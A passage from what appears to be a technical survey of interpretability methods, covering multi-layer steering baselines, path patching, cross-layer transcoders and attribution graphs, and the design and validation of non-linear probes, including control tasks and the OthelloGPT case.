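Changing more layers usually means a larger change overall, so a fair comparison has to match the total size of the interventions, which can be measured in more than one way. The lengths of twelve vectors of length 1 add up to 12, but the square root of their summed squares is about 3.5. A single-layer vector matched to them would therefore have a length of 12 or 3.5, and either could be too much for one layer. When Fawzi and colleagues varied the strength of their 12-layer vectors, success peaked at moderate strengths, while relevance and fluency dropped sharply beyond a strength of 2. Comparing each method at its own best strength, as well as at equal total size, would show whether the single-layer intervention did worse only because its vector was too strong.

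Comparing chosen layers with random ones shows whether a gain comes from which layers are steered or just from how many. In *TOPOSTEER*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards six personality traits at one, two or three layers. Each steered layer received a vector at full strength, so the total size of the intervention grew with the number of layers. The table gives the average probability, in percent, of the answer that fits the trait when the layers were chosen at random. For the last column, the researchers added the vectors one at a time and calculated each later vector from the already steered model.

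| Model | No steering | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 3 layers, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 75.4 | 73.4 | 76.0 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 85.8 | 83.1 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 62.0 | 61.6 | 63.4 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.2 | 86.8 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 83.0 | 82.9 | 82.7 |

In the Llama models, intervening on two or three random layers worked better than intervening on one, so a similar gain from carefully selected layers would not show that the selection helped. In the Qwen models, adding random layers made little difference or worsened the results. Selection clearly mattered in Qwen-3B, where the best rule for choosing layers reached 71.8% with one layer and 79.7% with three.

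Random *directions* are also a useful check. When Saadatinia and colleagues replaced their learned directions with random ones, toxicity in Gemma still fell by 0.062, compared with 0.075 for the full method at the same strength. Most of the full method's effect here may have come from disturbing the model at several layers. The random directions failed on the other three combinations of model and task, so the learned ones do matter there.

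Recalculating the vectors addresses a problem that arises only when several layers are steered. Steering layer 8 changes the hidden states at layer 15, so they no longer match the ones used to compute the layer 15 vector and may already contain part of the intended shift. Adding the original vector could then overshoot. However, the last column of the table shows no consistent benefit from recalculating. At three layers, it improved results by 1.6 to 2.6 points for Llama-3B, Qwen-3B and Qwen-7B, but worsened them by 2.7 points for Llama-8B. A multi-layer result is more convincing if it holds with both the original and the recalculated vectors than if it holds with only one kind.

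The prompts used to choose the layers and the strength should not also be used to compute the final score. Nguyen and colleagues built their vectors and ranked the layers on about 700 pairs of examples, then measured the effect on 100 others. Saadatinia and colleagues also built their vectors without the test prompts, but for each method they report the result at the strength that gave the largest reduction. This makes the results somewhat too favourable, especially for methods whose scores fluctuate as the strength changes.

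An interaction between layers should appear on more than one output scale. If a joint effect is superadditive in reciprocal rank or probability but additive in logit differences, the choice of scale is enough to explain the superadditivity. However, if patching layer 3 helps when layer 7 is also patched and hurts when it is not, the two effects are non-additive on every scale that preserves the order of the outputs.

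## Tracing an effect from one layer to the next

When two layers have a cross-interaction (xINT), the effect of one depends on the other, but the xINT value does not identify the route. The earlier layer may feed the later one directly or through a layer in between, or no information may pass between them and only a later step combines their outputs.

### Path patching

Suppose a model has three components, A, B and C, in that order. A writes *a*, which is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. B writes *b* = 2*a*. C writes *c*, and the output is *a* + *c*. C might multiply *a* and *b* (*c* = *a* × *b*) or just copy *b* (*c* = *b*). Either way, *c* is 2 and the output is 3 on the clean prompt, and both are 0 on the corrupted one.

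In both versions, noising A lowers the output by 3, noising B or C lowers it by 2, and xINT is −2 for every pair, so noising cannot distinguish them. Denoising B helps, because it restores 2 if C copies and nothing if C multiplies, but it does not show what else C depends on.

Path patching changes what one component sends to one later component without changing its other outputs. To test the connection from A to C, a researcher gives C the corrupted value of *a*, keeps B at its clean value, and leaves the clean *a* in the output sum.

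| Connection given the corrupted value | Loss if C multiplies | Loss if C copies |
|---|---|---|
| A to the output | 1 | 1 |
| A to B | 2 | 2 |
| A to C | 2 | 0 |

The last row shows whether C uses A's signal directly. The losses in the multiplying version sum to 5, but the output can fall by at most 3, so connections can interact just as components do.

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to study the IOI circuit. They run the model on the clean prompt with the corrupted output of one head, the sender, while holding all other heads at their clean outputs, and save the value that a later component, the receiver, computes. They then run the clean prompt again, replace only the receiver's value with the saved one, and measure the logit difference. Holding the heads in between fixed prevents the sender from affecting the receiver through them, and also prevents them from compensating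 for the change. The MLPs are free to change, so a "direct" connection may pass through several MLPs. Tracing an interaction between MLP layers would require holding the MLPs fixed as well.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths by giving each path its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers, f0 and f1, the output becomes

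f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0

When all four inputs are the same, this is the original network. The researcher changes only x3 to test whether f1 uses what f0 writes. Each additional layer doubles the number of paths, so a network with 32 layers has more than four billion paths, even when each layer counts as one unit.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this on induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern, in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. In the simplest account, the induction heads get the identity of the token before each position from a first-layer head, and everything else they use comes straight from the embeddings. The researchers fed unrelated text into every path through the induction heads that this account leaves out, and measured how much the model's prediction error changed. On their scale, 0% means that the account does no better than assuming the induction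 heads don't matter, and 100% means that the error stays the same on every token.

The simplest account scored 28.2%. Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own token raised the score to 48.6%, and letting the heads match a few more tokens of context raised it to 55.2%. One induction head also turned out to copy words that tend to recur, whether or not the context repeats, and adding paths for this behavior raised the score to 73.5%. Over a quarter of the effect was still unexplained, even though the model was very small and researchers thought they understood the mechanism.

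A high score means that the chosen paths are sufficient, but other paths may produce the same effect. If the output follows the majority of five identical heads, any three of them score 100%, and the test does not reveal the other two.

### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

Path patching requires researchers to guess which components to connect, and a whole head or MLP may do many unrelated things. Attribution graphs use smaller units and estimate all the connections between them at once for a single prompt. The units come from a transcoder, a network trained to imitate an MLP using many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

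Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built their graphs from cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

activations at layer k = JumpReLU(encoder k × residual stream at layer k)

estimated MLP output at layer n = sum over all k ≤ n of (decoder k→n × activations at layer k)

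JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to 0. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder matrices to reduce the sum of the error in the estimated MLP outputs and a sparsity penalty, which keeps most features inactive.

1. Swap the model's MLPs for the CLT. In an 18-layer model, this replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts. The test left out easy tokens, which the original predicted with more than 80% confidence.
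2. Tailor the replacement to one prompt. Freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at their values in the original run, and add back the CLT's remaining error at each layer. The output now matches the original exactly.
3. Draw the graph. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the errors and the output logits. The strength of an edge is the activation of the earlier feature times its connection weight. Because everything else is frozen, the edges leading into a feature add up to its input before the threshold.
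4. Prune the graph. Removing about nine tenths of the nodes typically reduces the behaviour explained by only 20%.

The model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed into features that promote the letters D, A and G, which feed into the answer.

Researchers may have to prune a graph much further before they can read it, which can make it less faithful to the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a related method in which about 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour on grammar tasks, but the smaller circuits that the researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

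A replacement model can produce the right output by the wrong mechanism, so Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs on the original model. They change a feature's activation, often by reversing its sign, and write the altered contribution into the original MLP outputs over a range of layers. Then they check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. On the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last digit but still got the sum's approximate size right. This description doesn't fit every case, since suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6.

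These checks keep the attention patterns fixed, as does the locally linear tracing of instructions in the previous section. Neither the graph nor the checks can therefore show a feature that works by changing where a head attends. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is why "National" has little weight in the acronym graph. In the acronym tests, they also picked the range of layers that suppressed the answer most, so the agreement looks somewhat better than it would with a range fixed in advance.

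CLT features can also be redundant. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that ablating most of them one at a time has no effect. On average, only about 185 features had an effect in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B. Researchers who move from layers to features therefore still need joint ablations.

### How crosscoders differ

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced a related tool, the crosscoder, which describes the model's states rather than its computations. In the basic version, each feature reads from the hidden states of all layers and helps reconstruct all of them. A feature can therefore depend on layers later than the ones it writes to, so it cannot be a step in a causal explanation. Other versions read from one layer and write only to that layer and later ones. The CLT is one such version, and it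 predicts MLP outputs.

Crosscoders are useful for following a feature whose direction changes from layer to layer. Lindsey and colleagues found that most features are strongest at one layer and fade above and below it, often gradually. The layers where a feature appears may not all help determine when it is active. *fmxcoders* reports that standard crosscoder features have decoder weights spread evenly over the layers, but that on average only one or two layers effectively drive each feature.

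### Can a cross-layer transcoder skip steps?

A CLT feature that writes to every later layer can also supply the result of a calculation that the model performs only in those layers. The CLT then represents a deep, multi-step circuit as a sum of shallow ones.

Researchers demonstrated this with a small network built by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Four neurons in the first layer detect the differences, and one neuron in the second layer combines them:

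e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, so *i* is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. The CLT they trained on all 16 inputs reproduced both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features were ever active. Instead, four first-layer features, each active for a different one of the four inputs that make the statement true, wrote the answer directly to the second layer's output. A feature such as ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) can do this, since it is 1 for the input (+1, −1, +1, −1) and 0 for the other 15. An ordinary transcoder for each layer did recover the second step.

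The shortcut gives the right answers but wrongly predicts the effects of interventions. On the input (+1, −1, +1, −1), setting *e* to 0 changes the network's answer from 1 to 0. In the CLT's version, the answer doesn't depend on *e*, so it would stay at 1. The network and the CLT can also disagree on new inputs. For a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the network gives 1, while four features of the form above give 0.

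The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because it penalises each active feature according to the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one long vector. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers has a joined vector of length √9 = 3, while nine features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 9. The penalty also levels off at high values, which favours the single feature even more. Penalising each layer separately, as Lindsey and colleagues did in their crosscoders, is an obvious remedy, but it made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers in an informal trial on CLTs for Qwen 3.

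The evidence from language models is preliminary. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while transcoders trained for each layer on the same data showed no such imbalance. In attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the contribution to the output came from the first two layers when the graphs used a CLT, but it was spread over all layers when they used per-layer transcoders. The CLT and per-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B came from different sources, so differences in training may explain some of this result.

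The two tools also led to different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B continues the text of a standard software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs, and steering those features changed the prediction to "selling". Steering them had a similar effect on an invented licence, so they are not part of a memorised text. The CLT graph had no such features and suggested pure memorisation. Nobody knows the model's true circuit, but the steering result supports the per-layer graph.

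Ameisen and colleagues have good reasons to let features span layers. Several layers may build one feature together, or a feature may stay in the residual stream. In either case, per-layer tools find a new copy of it at every layer. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a three-feature circuit becomes a graph with 13 features. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) also matched the original model's next token more often than per-layer transcoders did. Ameisen and colleagues do not present their graphs as proof, and they say that per-layer transcoders or even plain neurons can give useful results too. Lindsey and colleagues had warned in 2024 that a causal account based on cross-layer features probably differs from what the model does.

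Per-layer transcoders are not fully reliable either. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how closely a transcoder's output matches the real MLP's in the way it changes when the input changes slightly. In the late layers of three Gemma 3 models, transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 points below a sparse selection of the MLP's own neurons.

Path patching can reveal a step that a graph of features leaves out, because it can cut the connection between the two MLPs. Intervening on the features in the graph cannot reveal that step. When the connection is cut in the Boolean network, the network no longer gives the right answer. If both layers were adding to the same feature in parallel, cutting the connection would have little effect on the answer.

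### Dividing an output among its paths

In the multiplying version of the three-component example, path patching gave losses that added up to more than the whole output. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, November 2026) defines path scores that always add up exactly. The method moves the input in a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. At each point, it multiplies the derivatives along a path, which gives the effect of a tiny change travelling by that path alone. The path's contribution is the sum of these effects along the line.

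In the example, suppose *a* rises from 0 to 1. The direct path to the output always has derivative 1, so it contributes 1. C computes *a* × *b*, so its sensitivity to *a* is *b*, which equals 2*a* and averages 1 over this range. The path through B has derivative 2 × *a*, which also averages 1.

| Path | Removed from the clean run | Restored in the corrupted run | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to the output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
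| A to C | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| A to B to C | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The contributions add up because each path gets half of the product. This split hides the interaction, since the two paths into C look as independent as the first one. A researcher still has to patch the paths jointly to find out whether they depend on each other.

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They measured the patching effect of each of the 100 strongest paths from one neuron, once with the rest of the network intact and 3,000 times with a random selection of the 127 other neurons in its layer set to their baseline values. The contributions stayed close to the patching effects. The gap was much smaller than many of the changes in the patching effect between these conditions, so in this network the choice of method matters less than the state of the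 other neurons.

The neuron under study was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the network's score for 3, because its strong positive and negative paths cancelled each other almost exactly. No test of the neuron as a whole could have shown this cancellation.

They tested the method on digit recognisers, an image-recognition transformer and a model of the mouse retina, but not on a language model.

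### Where a probe's reading comes from

Attribution graphs usually explain a model's next token, but a model may represent something without expressing it in that token. For example, it may represent the toxicity of a message quoted in a neutral report, yet continue with a harmless word such as "removed". *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., August 2026) therefore traces the graph back from a linear probe's score to the earlier CLT features that produced it.

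Palit and colleagues first had to choose a layer. The layer with the most accurate probe is a poor choice, because it may only contain information that earlier layers added. They instead looked for the "belief layer", where the model forms the concept. They identified it as the layer where the average score of positive examples rises most steeply, provided that the probe's accuracy there is close to its peak. In Gemma-2-2B, this was layer 22 for toxicity, 21 for sentiment, 15 for multi-step reasoning and 14 for truthfulness.

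The distinction is useful, but a steep rise is an imperfect sign of where a concept forms. The score also rises if the hidden state simply gets larger, and the scores of negative examples might rise at the same layer. Toxicity is a doubtful case because much of the probe's score comes from two features that respond to slurs and expletives, and both read from the first layer. Layer 22 may only amplify a concept that the model formed much earlier. Alternatively, the CLT may have attributed effects of later layers to early features, as we would expect from the objection above.

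Palit and colleagues then ablated features that appeared only in the probe's graph, only in the next token's graph, or in both.

| Features ablated | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
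| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, the features that drive the probe's reading are largely separate from those that drive the next-token prediction. For truthfulness, most of the reading depends on features shared with the prediction. Features specific to the next token have a tiny effect on the probe, but this is limited evidence because features above the probe's layer cannot affect it. The method also needs an accurate probe. In Llama-3.2-1B, the truthfulness probe at the chosen layer was right only 55.2% of the time, and ablating the roughly 11 features found only in its graph did not change the score.

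### Which method to use after a joint test

Path patching is the natural first step when a joint test has identified two or three components. It needs no training. For each prompt, it takes two unaltered runs, which all connections share, and two more runs per connection. Searching without a prior result takes far more runs, since GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers.

An attribution graph is worth the effort when path patching confirms a connection but the researcher does not know what information it carries. Training the CLT is the most demanding part, because a model with 26 layers needs 351 decoder matrices, compared with 26 for per-layer transcoders. Trained CLTs already exist for some small models, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open library for training more. Because a CLT graph can skip steps in the model's computation, it makes sense to build a per-layer graph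 of the same prompt too, and to settle any disagreement between the two by path patching.

A crosscoder suits the narrower question of whether two interacting layers hold the same feature. In tests by Lindsey and colleagues, crosscoders took about twice as much training compute as separate autoencoders to reach the same training loss.

Complete path contributions are most useful when large effects may be cancelling each other out. Liu and colleagues found the 100,000 strongest paths through a 12-layer network with 128 neurons per layer in 11 minutes on a laptop. But for single neurons in GPT-2 small, the derivatives between just one pair of layers would take up 2.5 terabytes, so the method is currently realistic in language models only for larger units such as heads.

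If the joint test used a probe's score as its output measure, the graph should also start from that score. Palit and colleagues needed about 37 hours on one high-end graphics processor for four concepts in Gemma-2-2B, using a CLT that others had already trained. They spent most of that time predicting the probe's scores from individual features, while the ablations took three hours.

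## Choosing a non-linear probe and checking what it has learned

In the earlier toy example with two signs, *p* and *q*, a linear probe could decode each sign but not whether they agreed. A non-linear probe can decode whether they agree, but it may compute the answer itself from pieces of information that the model never combined.

### The main designs

Each design below turns a hidden state h into one score for a yes-or-no property, and a positive score means yes. The most common is an MLP with one hidden layer:

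score = w₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Each row of W₁, with its constant in b₁, is a linear probe called a hidden unit. ReLU sets a unit's negative outputs to 0, and w₂ and b₂ combine the results linearly.

Telling whether the two signs differ is an exclusive-or (XOR) problem. Neither sign helps on its own, which is why logistic regression stays at chance. An MLP needs only two hidden units:

score = ReLU(p + q) + ReLU(−p − q) − 1

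If the signs agree, one unit gives 2 and the other 0, so the score is 1. If they differ, both units give 0 and the score is −1.

A polynomial probe adds products of coordinates to the weighted sum. With products of two, it is

score = h · Qh + w · h + b

where the matrix Q holds a weight for each pair of coordinates. It solves the XOR problem with the single product *pq*.

A kernel probe compares h with stored training examples h₁ to hₙ:

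score = α₁k(h, h₁) + … + αₙk(h, hₙ) + b

The function k measures the similarity between h and h′, for example as (h · h′)² or exp(−γ|h − h′|²). With the squared dot product, two stored examples are enough for the XOR problem. If (1, 1) has weight 1/4 and (1, −1) has weight −1/4, the score for (*p*, *q*) is ((p + q)² − (p − q)²)/4, which equals *pq*.

An attention probe reads all the tokens of a prompt and learns which ones to rely on:

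weight of token t = exp(u · hₜ) / (sum of exp(u · hₛ) over all tokens s)

score = sum over tokens of weight × (v · hₜ) + b

An attention probe helps when the researcher does not know which token carries the property. If one token in 200 carries it, averaging all hidden states shrinks the signal 200-fold, while an attention probe can give that token nearly all the weight. But if the probe is given only one token, that token's weight is always 1, so the probe is linear and does no better on the XOR problem than any other linear probe.

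Hidden states in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters are often 4,096 numbers wide. For that width, the probes have these sizes:

| Probe | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Linear | 4,097 |
| Attention over tokens | 8,193 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 40,981 |
| MLP, 256 hidden units | 1,049,089 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 4,098,001 |
| Polynomial, all products of two | 8,394,753 |

A kernel probe has one weight per training example, but it also has to store the examples.

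Even the linear probe can memorise a small dataset. Barring coincidences, it can fit any yes-or-no labelling of 4,097 training examples, so only accuracy on held-out data is evidence that it has learned a general pattern. The held-out data should consist of whole prompts, because tokens from the same prompt resemble each other.

### Reading a property or computing it

If the hidden states preserve the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task, as Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Nanda describes the extreme case in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, where a powerful model used as the "probe" could recover the input from the hidden states and compute the property from scratch. The probe's accuracy would then be no evidence of what the original model had computed.

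A smaller non-linear probe can also mislead by computing a feature that the model has not yet computed. Suppose a model has read two numbers by layer 6 and adds them at layer 10. A linear probe for the sum might succeed only from layer 10 on, while an MLP probe could add the numbers itself and succeed at layer 6. A researcher who relied on the MLP probe would conclude that the model adds the numbers four layers earlier than it does.

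### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is to give the probe a second task that it can solve only by memorising. For a probe that predicts each word's part of speech, the procedure is as follows.

1. Assign every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set. "Walk" might become an adverb.
2. Label the whole corpus accordingly, so that "walk" is an adverb wherever it occurs.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these labels, with the same settings, and test it on held-out text.
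4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

Hewitt and Liang tried this with 45 parts of speech on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built on recurrent networks.

| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

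Replacing the linear probe with the large MLP raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real labels and 21.6 points on the random ones. The extra capacity was therefore used almost entirely to memorise words, and there is no sign of a non-linear code for parts of speech. Cutting the MLP to 10 hidden units made it much more selective and lowered accuracy on the real labels by only 0.1 points. Penalising large weights or training on fewer sentences could also improve selectivity. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise a probe, did not reliably improve it.

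The results were less clear when the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. With default settings, a bilinear probe, which multiplies two hidden states through one matrix, reached 89.0% and an MLP with one hidden layer reached 92.3%. But the MLP did slightly better on the control labels (93.0%) than on the real ones. When Hewitt and Liang chose settings to improve selectivity, the bilinear probe rose to 91.0% and the MLP fell to 90.5%, so the MLP's apparent advantage disappeared. An MLP with two hidden layers still reached 92.8%.

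Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Accuracy may have been higher on the first layer because individual words are easier to identify from it.

The method is still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applied it to part-of-speech tags, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as a standard check. The survey describes a control task simply as random labels for inputs, but each label has to belong to something that recurs across the training and held-out prompts. For a probe that judges whether statements about cities are true, each city could have its own random label. If every prompt is different and gets its own label, nothing learned in training carries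 over to the held-out prompts, so every probe scores at chance on the control task and selectivity is just accuracy minus chance.

Two objections concern what control accuracy measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters, so the task bears little resemblance to natural language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes were applied to an untrained model. Control accuracy therefore depends on how easily each word can be identified from the hidden states, as well as on the probe. This makes selectivity more useful for comparing probes on the same hidden states than for comparing layers or models.

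### Description length and usable information

A probe's accuracy after training doesn't show how much data it needed. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. If the property is easy to read from the hidden states, a probe needs few examples to predict the labels well, so the labels take fewer bits to transmit.

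Researchers usually calculate this with online coding. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) describes it as a running total in which the probe is trained on the labels so far and predicts the next ones, and each prediction adds −log₂(probability of the right label). In practice, researchers add labels to the training set in blocks.

In an example with 800 yes-or-no labels, the first 100 take 1 bit each to encode, because the probes have no earlier labels to learn from. Two probes then predict the next 100, the next 200 and the last 400, with both retrained before each block.

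| Labels already seen | New labels | Probe A, bits per label | Probe B, bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total bits | | 290 | 390 |

The probes end up equally good, but B needs 100 more bits because it learned more slowly. A probe that has to memorise words one by one would also learn slowly.

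Usable information asks how much a given family of probes can extract, leaving aside how fast it learns:

usable information = lowest cost without the hidden state − lowest cost with it

Both losses are averages in bits per label, and each is the lowest that any probe in the family can achieve. In the XOR example, the hidden state contains 0 usable bits for linear probes and 1 bit for MLPs. Ordinary mutual information, which doesn't restrict the probe, is 1 bit in both cases. Mutual information also can't measure a model's progress, because the hidden states of a whole prompt never contain more information about a property than the prompt itself. Usable information can increase from layer to layer as the model puts the property into a form that simple probes can read.

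### An untrained network and a ladder of probe sizes

Another check is to train the same probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Such a network still passes on information about its input. If the probe does equally well on this network, it can compute the property from the input without using anything the model learned.

Training a range of probes is also worthwhile, because the result of comparing one linear probe with one MLP depends too much on the two probes' settings.

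1. Save one set of hidden states and use the same training, validation and test prompts for every probe.
2. Train a linear probe, then MLPs with, for example, 2, 10, 50 and 256 hidden units.
3. Give each probe the same number of attempts at finding a good learning rate and weight penalty, and choose among them on the validation prompts.
4. Report test accuracy for each size on the real labels, the control labels and the untrained network.

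Equal tuning matters because a linear probe scores poorly both when it is badly tuned and when the information is encoded non-linearly. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) found that too strong a weight penalty cut a linear probe's accuracy at one layer from 97.8% to 41.8%. Comparing that probe with a well-tuned MLP would have made much of the information at that layer seem non-linearly encoded.

A probe can pass all of these checks and still compute the property itself. An MLP with only two hidden units can combine *p* and *q*, and one that small has little capacity to memorise words. It may also learn quickly, and it fails on an untrained network if only the trained model represents *p* and *q*. The checks are good at detecting memorisation and computation from the raw input, but not a simple combination of features that the model learned. The Othello probe probably combined features in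 this way.

### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, OthelloGPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. It was given only the list of moves so far. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation cannot explain this, because a version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still made only 0.02% illegal predictions.

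They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. At the best layer, a linear probe was wrong on 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. An MLP probe was wrong on only 1.7%. On an untrained network it was wrong on at least 25.4%, so the MLP was not reconstructing the board from the moves alone.

To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues edited hidden states until the probe reported one disc in a different state. They did this by gradient descent, repeatedly nudging the hidden state in the direction that most reduced the difference between the probe's reading and the intended board:

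new h = h − (step size) × (gradient of the probe's error with respect to h)

The researchers expected an edit at one layer to fail because later layers would still draw on unedited information, so they edited five successive layers at the last token. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

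The evidence for a non-linear code looked strong. The non-linear probes did much better than the linear ones, a baseline ruled out the simplest objection, and an intervention succeeded. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

Nanda was suspicious of such powerful techniques and looked at individual neurons. Some were active on every other move. On odd moves, one neuron in layer 5 responded to white on one square and black on another. On even moves, it responded to the opposite colours. The model plays both sides, so it made sense for it to represent whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. A linear probe trained only on odd moves, or only on even ones, was nearly perfect on those moves. It also worked reasonably well on the other half with its output reversed.

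Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, repeated the comparison with the new labels. These are the lowest error rates at any layer in the two papers:

| Probe | Labels | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| MLP | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

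With the right labels, the linear probe made fewer errors than the MLP had with the wrong ones. The interventions also became simpler. Adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the hidden states changed a disc's owner with 0.10 errors on average, about the same as the gradient method. Adding an "empty" direction removed a disc with 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method. Nanda and colleagues still had to edit several layers, and they suspect self-repair is one reason.

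Nanda guesses that the 2022 probe read two linear features, "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour", and combined them by XOR. This would also explain why editing through that probe worked. If the features are *p* and *q*, each coded as +1 or −1, their XOR corresponds to the product *pq*, whose gradient is *q* with respect to *p* and *p* with respect to *q*. Following the gradient therefore changes the two linear features, which the model uses. A successful edit through a non-linear probe is evidence that the model uses something the probe reads, but the model may not store the property in the form the probe computes.

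*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that a linear probe can read the board with relative labels, even in a single-layer version of OthelloGPT. Guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game is right 61.8% of the time, so a probe can get part of its accuracy on this task without any information about the particular game.

### When the label is wrong

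If a non-linear probe does better than a linear one, the researcher may thus be probing for the wrong property. A simple test would have revealed this in Othello. The researcher divides the data by a second variable, such as whose turn it is, and trains a linear probe on each part. If each probe works but a linear probe trained on all the data fails, the property is probably a combination of that variable and a linear feature. If the probes' directions reverse from one part to the other, this suggests that the combination is an XOR.

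Whether a representation is linear can depend on how we label the quantity it represents. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron whose value is the square of a distance. It represents distance non-linearly but squared distance linearly, and squared distance may be the natural quantity for calculating gravity. This does not make every representation linear by definition, because the better label depends partly on what later layers use, which researchers can test by intervening. A researcher who tries many labels should choose among them on one set of prompts and confirm the choice on another.

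### Circles, curves and shells

Some features need more than one direction but don't need a non-linear probe. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could count as two separate features if they vary independently, but the two coordinates of a circle cannot because each constrains the other. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B suggested that the models use these circles to add days or months.

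A circle lies in a plane, so two weighted sums recover a point's position exactly, and Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in this sense. A linear probe can therefore identify the day of the week, but it can still fail on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the day is Monday, Wednesday or Friday. No straight line separates those three days from the other four on the circle, because other days lie between them. An MLP would separate them, and the gap between the two probes would again come from the question.

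Numbers and counts can lie on curves of this kind. Some models appear to place numbers on a helix, which in simplified form puts the number *n* at

(cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10), n/10)

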